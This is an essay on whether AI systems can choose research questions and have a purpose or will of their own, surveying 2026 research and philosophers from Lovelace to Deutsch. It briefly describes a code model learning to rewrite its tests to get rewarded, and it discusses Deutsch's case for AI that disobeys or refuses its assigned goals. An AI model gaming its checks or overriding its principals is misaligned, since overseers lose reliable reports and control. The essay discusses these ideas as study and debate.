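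This counts against the idea that checking must lag behind producing. With Lean making the final check, agents could do much of the laborious refereeing, and a false claim failed quickly. But ninety people volunteered because the problem was the most famous in mathematics, and an ordinary machine-made theorem may not attract any readers. In the second batch of First Proof, it took 30 experts to grade just 39 solutions.

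Canonicalisation normally takes years, so ten days is too short to test it, but there were some first steps. The shortened code may make the proof's structure easier to see, and in that time the company Axiom extended the method to a wider family of number systems, assuming three published theorems hold. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Claude, thinks its difficulty shows that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. If so, the right proof has yet to be found, and nobody knows whether a person or a machine will find it.

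For the meantime, Tao proposes that researchers not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a proof checker has confirmed every line. This rule would keep people involved for the same reason that a tax return needs a human signature, and better machines would not remove that reason.

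## Can machines find the questions worth asking?

Tao's rule about talks applies to results that somebody already has. Someone must first decide which result to look for, and in the successes of 2026 a person nearly always made that choice.

The history of the fifth-degree equation shows how much this can involve. Schoolchildren learn a formula that solves any quadratic equation with square roots, and sixteenth-century Italians found similar formulas for the third and fourth degrees, but nobody could find one for the fifth. By 1824 Niels Henrik Abel had settled this stated problem by proving that no such general formula exists. Yet some fifth-degree equations, such as x⁵ = 2, do have solutions that can be written with roots, and Évariste Galois chose to ask what distinguishes them. He framed the question in a form he could work on, by studying which rearrangements of an equation's solutions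 preserve the relations between them. To answer it, he invented the concept of a group, which treats all these rearrangements as a single object.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas Galois's idea transformed algebra. By late 2026 machines had often done work like Abel's. There is much less evidence that they can choose a problem, frame it or invent the concept it needs.

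### Einstein's falling man

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot invent new principles, and builds on a distinction the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce drew between kinds of inference. Peirce used the example of a bag of beans. If all the beans in the bag are white, I can conclude that any handful I take from it is white, which is deduction. If every handful I take out is white, I can conclude that the whole bag is white, which is induction. If I find white beans on the table beside the bag, I can guess that they came from it. This is abduction, inferring what would explain a surprising fact. It can go wrong, but it can start from a single observation.

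In its mild form, abduction only picks an explanation from a known list, as a doctor does when diagnosing a rash, and language models do this routinely. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, is concerned with the stronger form, where the explanation is a principle nobody has stated. His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. In 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fit nearly all the evidence. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that two kinds of mass are equal, which is why all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce.

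Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of two objects, the floor reaches both at once, just as if they had fallen. Since the physicist could not tell this from gravity, Einstein proposed that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which became the equivalence principle.

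Zahavy argues that the leap depended on a bodily sense of weight and motion, which a system that handles only text lacks. He grants that a model could plausibly have derived the rest of the theory if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions. It might have avoided the mistake of 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right measure of curvature, wrongly concluded that it contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity, and lost two years. To make up for the missing bodily sense, Zahavy proposes simulated worlds in which a system can intervene, for instance by cutting the elevator's cable.

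The point about missing errors is weaker than it looks, because an error need not come from a measurement. By Zahavy's own account, Einstein began from a conflict between theories, because Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly find such a contradiction in the literature, though not the axiom that resolves it.

The claim about the body has drawn more objections. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point out that Max Planck needed no simulated sensation to explain the radiation of hot bodies in 1900, which he did by supposing that energy comes in amounts proportional to frequency. They suspect that machines instead lack a physical mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force a change of mind. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that people with bodies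 built up the diagrams and notation of science, but that nobody needs a body to use them. He documents one episode in which a model looked at a figure from a theory of gravitational waves, guessed that its central structure was equivalent to one astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then verified the guess. One case can refute the claim that machines never do this, which is all Farmer uses it for, but recognising that two known structures are equivalent is a much smaller step than proposing a new law of gravity.

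Asking a current model to invent relativity would not test invention, because its training text is full of relativity. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) therefore uses small artificial problems in which the natural answer is wrong. The simplest gives a model a chain of three sets with the middle one missing. The sets at both ends have one element each, so the obvious guess is that the middle one does too. But the rules require a middle set of at most three elements, with a swap operation that moves something and leaves the links to the ends undisturbed. The only answer is a set with one element that stays put and two that trade places, so the model has to invent two elements that do not appear in the data.

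Three of the strongest of the 14 models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the rules, and the correct answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. So a model can abandon its default answer when the constraints rule it out. But Shi and colleagues supplied the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to find both himself. Their test covers one step of the leap, but not the step Zahavy cares most about.

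### Turing's clerk

Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, doubts that there is a single leap. Zahavy limited his proposal about simulated worlds to physics, while Gangloff examines how mathematicians arrived at their concepts. He finds at least four routes and thinks skill at one probably does not carry over to the others.

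Some concepts come from studying an existing practice mathematically. In 1936, when "computer" still meant a person who calculated, Alan Turing realised that he could define what a clerk does when mechanically following a rulebook and prove theorems about it. The result was the Turing machine. Other concepts come from science. In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a quantity from the physics of heat, to distinguish abstract systems that no known measure could tell apart. Others are by-products of work on a hard problem, as groups were for Galois, and some come from connecting fields that seemed unrelated.

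Gangloff thinks Turing's case is the hardest for machines, even though language models have absorbed far more records of people calculating than Turing ever saw. The models lack anything that would make calculating, out of everything in those records, stand out as worth formalising.

He contrasts this with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind. In both, a language model writes candidate programs, an automatic test scores what they produce, and the model revises the best ones. They have found better constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can pick in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve has also improved the bounds on how many equal balls can touch a central one, and found faster ways to multiply matrices. But people had already decided that the answer would be a set of points, an arrangement of balls or a procedure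 for multiplying. Gangloff concedes that a machine could score a new formalisation by how many theorems follow from it. But Turing had no formalisations to score until he saw that a clerk's work could be formalised.

People also choose questions because the answers would help them solve other problems. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey built a curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and proposed that the curve would break a rule that mathematicians expected such curves to obey. This gave mathematicians a reason to prove the rule, and Andrew Wiles, with Richard Taylor, proved enough of it to settle Fermat's theorem. Theorem-proving programs already work backwards from a goal to lemmas that would prove it, but Frey's curve was not on any list of candidates until he built it.

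Gangloff argues that if current systems only recombine what they have learned, more computing power would make them search the same space more thoroughly but would not enlarge it, so the harder kinds of invention would be out of reach in principle. He acknowledges that he has not proved the premise. He infers it mainly from the observation that when an AI system chooses what to search for, its headline results are nearly all examples or counterexamples, the kinds of result that trying combinations produces.

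A simpler explanation for the pattern is that people used these systems to find examples and counterexamples because a program can score them. Engineers set up FunSearch to give a fixed type of answer, but a general language model can write down any definition. Gangloff also admits that every new definition consists of older pieces, so recombination alone cannot mark the boundary. As a test, he suggests that a real concept is short and makes it possible to prove results that nobody could prove before, whereas a mere example is long and specific to its problem.

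By that test, the largest result since Gangloff's paper supports his view. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a very long chain of arguments of a known type rather than a short new concept. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture connected two distant existing fields, which Gangloff expected machines to be able to do. Still, the lack of an invented concept by the end of 2026 is far from proof that machines can't invent one. He calls his view a bet, which he would lose if a system proposed a new kind of object that later work vindicated.

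### Ideas before and after the experiment

Few researchers invent a concept like the group. Most choose among modest projects, and experiments have compared machines with people at proposing these. The most careful began with a blind comparison in seven areas of language-processing research. Experts rated proposals from other experts and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and found the machine's more novel. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 human ideas and 24 machine ideas, without revealing the source. Each researcher spent about a hundred hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers, also unaware of the source, scored the results from 1 to 10.

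| Average score | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | Machine ideas, as proposals | Machine ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The machine ideas started ahead on every measure but finished behind on all of them. With only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant, but the machine ideas' larger fall is.

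The design of the comparison probably explains some of that fall. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that each person contributed one idea, while the machine drew on a very large number of attempts. Anyone who picks the most impressive of thousands of proposals will tend to pick those that look better than they are. As with the imperfect checker, extra attempts do not help much if nobody can recognise the good ones. People could not reliably recognise good proposals either, since expert scores for a proposal were in most cases only weakly related to the scores of the finished project.

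Later work finds the same pattern in newer systems. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) returns to the experts' ratings of proposals and finds that the more novel an idea seemed, the less feasible the experts thought it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that many models scored above 0.6 for novelty but below 0.5 for feasibility on one benchmark. It also cites evidence that language models acting as judges overvalue novel-sounding ideas that later have little impact. Epoch AI's trouble with research directions that nobody could turn into an experiment looks like the same weakness.

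Some systems now go from hypothesis to finished paper. Sakana's AI Scientist, released in 2024, generates an idea for a machine learning project, writes and runs the code, and drafts the article. How capable such systems appear depends heavily on the scoring. *SciDER* (2026) reports that the best version of its system scored 63 for the novelty of its motivations and 36 for feasibility. The benchmark calculates novelty from an idea's distance to existing papers and feasibility from the influence of the papers it draws on, so a project could score well on both and still not work.

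### Choosing which experiment to run

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, gave each of six models from autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent language-processing papers with their code and no hint about what to do next. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, set a success threshold for each, forecast whether the experiment would reach it, and ranked the five. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

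A panel of models judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. Most proposals built on the paper directly, and just 19 opened a new direction. On one paper, the four larger models, alone and as teams, all wrote down the same experiment first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the proposals that went beyond the paper and were not obvious, so even the strongest models differ a lot in this ability.

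The models were worse at telling which of their own ideas was best. A model's top choice matched the panel's favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the first experiment the model had written down. The judges were also models, and two of the three were among those being tested, so their favourites may not be the ones a good scientist would pick.

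Results look very different when the model is given the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but tests only the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a model on. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, does the implementation. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two on each problem, and the models are measured against the best of them.

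The score is the expert's computing time divided by the model's, so if the expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a result and the model needs 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025 the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months. This is strong evidence that machines can do the experimental part of this judgement, at least in AI research. But Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easy verification, the conditions in which machines have done well elsewhere.

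In the natural sciences feedback is slower, so it is useful to predict an experiment's outcome before running it. *SciPredict* (2026) found in April that models predicted correctly 14 to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right about 80% of the time on outcomes they considered predictable without an experiment and about 5% of the time on those they considered unpredictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' predictions, but not the models', to decide which experiments to skip. Models newer than those of spring 2026 may do better.

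### Is taste a pattern or a membership?

The optimistic view of these results is that taste is a skill that can be learned from the record of past research. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations, and the model was rewarded for identifying that paper from the titles and abstracts. The best model was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It had to choose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

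The skill carried over to papers from 2025, after the training data ended, and the judge scored 83.1% on them. Models trained only on computer science also improved in mathematics and physics. Tong and colleagues then used a judge of this kind to train a second model to propose ideas. Other language models preferred its ideas to those of the same model before this training about four times in five. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the machine ideas in the Stanford experiment fell behind at that stage. In a related project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small trained models matched or beat much larger ones at predicting which of two ideas had done better, but they were not tested on choosing real projects.

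Some mathematicians expect much more. Klainerman reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted that July that AI would be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. *Math after AI*, an essay on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, warns that anyone who hopes machines are inherently unable to pose problems or build theories will be disappointed.

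Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible. He wrote in October, after OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and argues that even hard proofs are no evidence that a machine can form concepts. Published mathematics records ideas after someone has put them into words, so a model trained on it has no record of how a concept first took shape. Models also improve by minimising an error that people have defined, and he asks what error anyone could have minimised to discover calculus.

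Expected citations are an attempt to supply such a measure, but Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, thinks it is the wrong kind. He thinks the scarce part of mathematics is deciding which definitions are worth making and which objects deserve names. A trained ranker optimises an existing measure, but a definition is good if people can later build on it, which nobody knows at the time of ranking. The Academy of Sciences in Paris rejected Galois's manuscript as unclear in 1831, he died the next year, and it was not published until 1846, so no record of approval from his lifetime would have singled it out. This case is also a problem for defenders of human taste, because the best mathematicians in Paris missed the manuscript's value too.

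Like Collas, Tong and colleagues locate the standard of taste in a community, drawing on David Hume's idea that it can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They disagree with Collas about whether a system needs to do more than predict that verdict. As long as the community's preferences don't change, prediction may be good enough, and a company choosing among modest projects would have little reason to ask for more.

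However, communities change their minds about what they value. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won jobs by beating rivals in equation-solving duels, and they kept their best formulas secret. Windows on Theory uses this to show that the prestige of proving theorems is fairly recent. It adds that people remember Euclid and al-Khwarizmi less for their discoveries than for organising what others had found. A judge trained on verdicts from 1540 would have poorly predicted what mathematicians wanted in 1900. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, argues that mathematicians choose problems partly by whether they find them beautiful or surprising, and that such judgements belong to a culture with a history and shared heroes. A machine could learn to imitate these judgements, but whether it could help change them depends partly on whether mathematicians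 would listen to it.

Collas wrote in August that no system yet does the choosing, but he knows of nothing that prevents one from proposing its own definitions, and he would not bet against scale making this possible. Even then, he argues, someone would have to recognise a good choice as good.

AI companies have the strongest reasons to hand over this work, but they had not visibly done so. Kanke cites a 2026 risk assessment in which METR examined the agents inside four leading laboratories and saw no sign that any laboratory let them set its research agenda or budget. The laboratories may have been cautious about giving up control as well as doubtful of the agents' taste. Windows on Theory gives a reason for caution in basic science that would still apply if models improved. G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that number theory had no warlike use, and it later became the basis of public-key cryptography.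 If the value of a question can take decades to appear, nobody could soon verify that a community of machines was choosing questions as well as the people it had replaced.

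## Can a machine have a purpose or will of its own?

People who choose a research question usually have a purpose for the answer, even if only to satisfy their curiosity. Many who accept that machines can prove theorems still think the purpose has to come from a person. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, gave the popular version of this view in a 2017 talk: "Machines have instructions. We have purpose."

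Kasparov's match against Deep Blue illustrates three things people mean by a purpose of one's own. Deep Blue pursued a goal, because whatever Kasparov played, it searched for replies that would lead to a win. It did not choose the goal, since the program could not decide to let a nervous opponent win or to give up chess. Nor did it care about the goal. Kasparov was bitter about losing, but losing would have made no difference to Deep Blue.

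A system steers if it tends to bring about some outcome in varied circumstances and corrects its course when something gets in the way. It chooses if it can adopt, revise and drop goals, including one that somebody else gave it. It cares if success or failure matters to the system itself. A newborn baby cares about milk without having chosen to, while a program that drew a new goal from a list every morning would, in a thin sense, choose without caring. People who deny that a machine can have a will usually mean that it can't choose, and sometimes that it can't care, but few of them would deny that it steers.

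Steering and choosing also come in degrees. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system on how strongly it pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, likewise describes agency along several dimensions rather than by a single correct definition. By these standards, an agent that spends a week rebuilding a program scores high on planning but low on autonomy, because it started only when someone told it to.

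### Machines that only follow orders

The oldest argument dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the Engine could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Applied to purpose, the argument is that a machine does only what people know how to order, and that merely carrying out orders adds no purpose to them. Any purpose in a machine's work therefore belongs to the person who gave the orders.

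Lovelace did not think this made the Engine's results trivial. People had to know the steps, but the Engine could then produce answers nobody had worked out. Her example was the moon's motion, for which several astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients and agreed exactly on only 101. The Engine could have settled the rest. But she thought it had no power to anticipate a truth by itself.

Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed that the evidence available to her gave no reason to think machines could originate anything. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough speed and storage it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can think for itself, the Engine could have done so too, given the right program.

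Turing also took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his own creativity, but thought they would then have to say the same when a person or a book surprises us. In his view, the objection rested on a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its earlier replies how it would answer new numbers.

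That is a good answer to the claim that machines produce nothing new, but it does little to show that a machine has a purpose of its own. Nobody thinks a pocket calculator has one, yet it can surprise someone who has multiplied carelessly.

Turing's better reply was that machines can learn. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the behaviour just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make it more likely. Such signals carry little information, so the teacher would also need to give orders in some language. The machine might store the statements that the teacher says "Do your homework now" and that whatever the teacher says is true, and so start on the homework. Turing thought the machine could produce some orders itself, such as one to avoid a method that had proved slower.

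By 2026 the premise that machines do only what people know how to order was plainly false. An OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Nobody at the company had known how, so nobody could have ordered the steps. Training can produce unplanned goals as well as unplanned methods. If developers reward a program whenever its code passes a set of tests, it may learn to get past the tests by any means, including rewriting them, which the developers neither ordered nor wanted.

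But a goal that nobody intended is not necessarily the machine's own. If a programming error had made Deep Blue steer towards losing, it would not have chosen that goal, just as it had not chosen to win. So learning gives a machine goals that nobody assigned, but this does not show that the machine can choose or care about them.

The same doubt applies to people. Turing asked who could be certain that their original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by teaching. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* makes the point general by rejecting any criterion of thinking that, applied consistently, implies that people don't think. The rule is also worth applying to criteria for having a purpose, several of which have trouble meeting it.

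### Borrowed goals

Other critics accept that machines can learn but argue that they have no purpose of their own. In these critics' view, a machine's activity has a point only because people built it or use it for something, so its purpose is borrowed from those people.

*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) uses an encyclopedia to illustrate the intuition that a machine's purposes are borrowed from people. The book contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. If its contents were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think there was somebody inside, but the program's goal of answering correctly would still be borrowed. On this view, even a chess computer, which has to defeat its user, is only that person's tool or toy. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument".

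Dennett gives the example of a soft-drink machine that accepts American quarters. It sometimes accepts a worthless slug, which counts as a mistake only because the owners want quarters. Suppose they move the machine to Panama, where for years the government issued a coin that vending machines could not distinguish from a quarter. The owners now want Panamanian coins, which the machine accepts without any internal change, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The machine's purpose, and therefore what counts as an error, depends on the people who put it there.

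In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. He gets so good at following them that his written answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running any program is in the same position. If the symbols mean nothing to the computer, it can't want anything either, because a want is always for something. The usual reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole room, including the instructions. Searle answers that he could memorise the instructions, work outdoors and still not know any Chinese.

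Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and held only that running a program isn't enough to produce what a brain produces. People often wrongly cite him as saying that machines can't think.

Dennett lists Haugeland among the philosophers who doubt that human minds have some special underived meaning. But Haugeland also wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". The computer scientist Terry Winograd revived the remark in 2024. Orange Pill Wiki's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* explains caring in this sense as the condition of a creature whose existence is at stake in what it does. By that definition, a chatbot's sympathetic phrases would not count as caring.

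Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, reached a similar view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He thought a computer could decide by calculating, but that choosing takes judgement, which comes from living a human life. He also thought some work, such as a judge's, should stay with people even if a machine could give the same rulings. Better machines would not answer this claim, because it is about what people ought to permit.

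Dennett replies that human purposes also come from something else. A shopping list on paper means something only because of the shopper's plans. If the shopper memorises the list instead, he argues, whatever stores it in the brain gets its meaning in the same way. The plans themselves come from a creature that natural selection, a process without purposes, designed as a survival machine for its genes. If human purposes can be real despite this origin, a machine's purposes can't be ruled out just because they came from elsewhere.

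Dennett illustrated the parallel with a story. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until then. You build a robot to carry the capsule around, find energy and avoid danger. You can't foresee what it will meet, so it has to form its own plans, and perhaps alliances with robots on similar missions. Its goals all derive from your wish to survive. By Dennett's account, your relationship to your genes is roughly like the robot's relationship to you. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994), he recalled his astonishment that philosophers dismissed this as too radical, when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

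Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, thinks the biology is less settled than that. A programmer's design explains what a program does, so Dennett needs natural selection to explain what human minds do in the same way. Some philosophers of biology deny that it can. Suppose an animal has two offspring, one with a useful new trait. The other dies, and the survivor passes the trait to her daughter. The daughter has the trait because it arose by mutation and she inherited it, and whether her uncle lived or died made no difference. On this view, mutation creates new traits and selection only eliminates some of them. Defenders of selection answer that over many generations, each round of selection determines which creatures are there to mutate next. Nanay argues that Dennett's symmetry between minds and machines holds only if the defenders are right.

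Dennett probably does not need the exact symmetry to answer the borrowed-goals argument. He needs only the weaker point that a purpose is no less one's own for having come from outside, and everyday life supports it. People get many of their aims from parents, teachers and advertisers. A woman who became a doctor because her mother was one still has medicine as her own purpose.

Unlike the soft-drink machine, she can't be reassigned by anyone else. The machine's owner can decide tomorrow that it is for Panamanian coins, and then it is. A language-model agent in 2026 is mostly like the machine in this respect, because an operator can change what it works towards by editing a sentence in its instructions. But training also leaves tendencies that the operator's instructions don't easily override, such as declining certain requests. The difference is a matter of degree, and engineers could make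 a system much harder to reassign if they wanted to.

### Life and the body

Some philosophers hold that nothing can matter to a system unless it is alive, or at least has a body with needs. Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, argued that any room contains endless facts, and a person notices the few that bear on what they need. A program has no needs, so someone must supply rules about which facts are relevant, then rules about when those rules apply, and so on without end. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) thought that programs that learn from examples instead of rules would generalise as people do only if they shared human needs, desires and emotions, and had something like a human body.

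Language models have no needs, yet they pick out the relevant facts in a legal dispute or a physics problem fairly well. This largely answers the part of Dreyfus's argument that concerns ability. The models can do this because they learned from text by people who did have needs, and that text reflects what people find relevant. So Dreyfus may have been right that relevance depends on needs, but wrong that a system must have needs to recognise what is relevant.

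Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the way living things keep themselves going, make an argument that depends less on ability. A bacterium must keep rebuilding its membrane and machinery or die, so the sugar it swims towards is good for it whatever anyone thinks. On this view, things can matter only to a system that has to keep itself in existence, because only for such a system can they go well or badly. People supply a computer's electricity and repairs, so nothing matters to the computer. A column published by New Hampshire Public Radio (2017) draws the same contrast. People designed a self-driving car's intention to avoid an obstacle, while even the most primitive organism seems to have interests of its own in light, food and survival.

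Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer will have a will. They reason that a human will belongs to a living organism, which is a kind of complex system that no mathematics can model well enough to reproduce, and that computers can run only mathematical models.

This argument would work only if a machine had to copy the organism to get the same result. Pocket calculators do arithmetic without modelling a brain, and machines might be able to pursue goals without modelling one either. Landgrebe and Smith used similar reasoning to conclude that machines would not master human language, a conclusion that looks much less convincing now that language models hold long conversations on any subject.

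Several philosophers argue that agency requires much less than life. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares two ways of training a program. In supervised learning, a program might learn to label photographs by having its answers corrected. Its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, so it only has to get each answer right. In reinforcement learning, a program that plays a game receives rewards for how the whole game goes. It may learn to give up a piece now because this leads to a better position ten moves later. Butlin argues that the game-playing program is an agent and the photo-labelling program is not, because only the game-playing program learns to use the effects of its actions to do well.

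By this standard, a language model trained only to predict the next word would not be an agent, but one that developers then rewarded for completing long tasks probably would be. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines an agent as something that can model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. Machines could also meet this definition.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Christian List compares AI systems to organisations. Companies, courts and states pursue goals, form views about their situation and act on them, sometimes in ways that no single member wanted. They have no bodies of their own and presumably no feelings. List argues that AI systems are a second kind of non-human agent and raise many of the same moral and legal problems. If a company can have goals, then having goals doesn't require a living body. An enactivist could reply that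 a company depends on the living people in it, which is true, but computers also have people around them.

None of this shows that anything matters to a machine. Turing noted that his rewards and punishments did not presuppose any feelings on the machine's part. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of slides from 2026, Butlin leaves open when a learning system could have experiences that feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that such an experience represents something as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. That leaves the question of what an internal state needs in order to represent something this way, and the further question of whether the state is conscious.

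The enactivists' own requirement can be used to argue against them. Suppose engineers built an agent that had to pay for its computing out of its earnings and would shut down for good if it ran out of money. It would have to keep itself going, and things could go well or badly for it. If enactivists accept that something would matter to this agent, they must also accept that caring does not require biology. If they don't, they need to add a requirement, such as a metabolism, and explain why it makes the difference. Dennett argues more generally that people are a sort of robot, self-controlling and self-sustaining mechanisms that natural selection designed. He allows that trying to repeat this with other materials may be wildly ambitious, but says it would not break any law of nature, as a perpetual motion machine would.

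Being alive is also a poor guide to having a will. Few people think bacteria have a will, and hunger strikers use theirs to act against the interests of their bodies.

### The ability to refuse

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, believes that all thinking is computation, so a suitable program could think as people do. He calls such a program an "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). But in his view no existing program is an AGI, and the usual way of building programs leads away from one.

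Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses, with no fixed objective that determines when they are done. Objectives are themselves ideas, which people invent and modify as they go. A program that cannot question its assigned goal cannot take part in this process, so it does not think, in his sense of the word, and its goals are not its own.

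Deutsch says every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the program's attention more narrowly to lines that lead to winning. An AGI could learn to win too, but it could also decide in the middle of a game to play the most interesting continuation, invent another game, or refuse to play. A chess program can't do any of this, because the narrowing that makes it good at chess excludes such ideas. Deutsch jokes that developers should stop building a Totally Obedient Moron and aim for a Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application.

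Deutsch concludes that developers will have to give up their standard method of defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. He says they cannot simply train for disobedience either, and compares this to making disobedience a compulsory school subject with a test at the end of term.

Deutsch allows that a machine could have purposes of its own. He writes that an AGI would be a person, and that building one would be more like raising a child than like programming. Building an AGI that could not help playing chess would, in his view, be as wrong as raising a child without the ability to choose a path in life. In an interview, Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, he adds that an AGI would own the computer it ran on and, if hired, would have the rights of an employee. He also says that language models are going in a great direction, but one that is "almost the opposite" of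 AGI.

Deutsch's account of chess programs does not fit language models very well. If asked, a model will play the most interesting move instead of the best one, or invent a new game, and it can also decline a request. Its designers did not exclude these options. Deutsch would presumably answer that the model plays the interesting move because the user asked and declines because its developers trained it to. That is fair, but people also learn from others when to say no. If a refusal that a person has learned can still count as their own, learning alone does not stop a machine's refusal from counting as its own.

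A more basic reply is that Deutsch ties creativity too closely to freedom. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and the results of 2026 are consistent with this. Developers trained models by the method Deutsch wants them to abandon and gave them problems the models had not chosen, and the models produced proofs that had eluded mathematicians for decades. Deutsch had written that forcing a person's creativity into a single channel impairs it, but that does not seem true of these models when they work on stated problems. His view of motives is more convincing. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and a model that proves an assigned theorem has not chosen any.

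Deutsch has also accepted a possible test. In 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, Windows Central reported.

This is somewhat at odds with the interview, in which he said that the sign of an AGI would be a theory explaining what general intelligence is, not the machine's behaviour. The story would also be the weakest evidence in the test, because a language model can write a plausible account of why it chose anything, including a problem that a user assigned. Someone would have to compare the account with a record of how the work began. Researchers have started to observe what models do when they are free to pick a task.

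### Wanting to have one's wants

Refusing an order is only one way of having a will. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from most animals in having desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts who both crave the drug and also want to stop. One hates his craving and wants his desire to stop to win. When he takes the drug, he feels that something has moved him against his will. The other doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt called someone like the second addict a wanton, and did not count him as a person.

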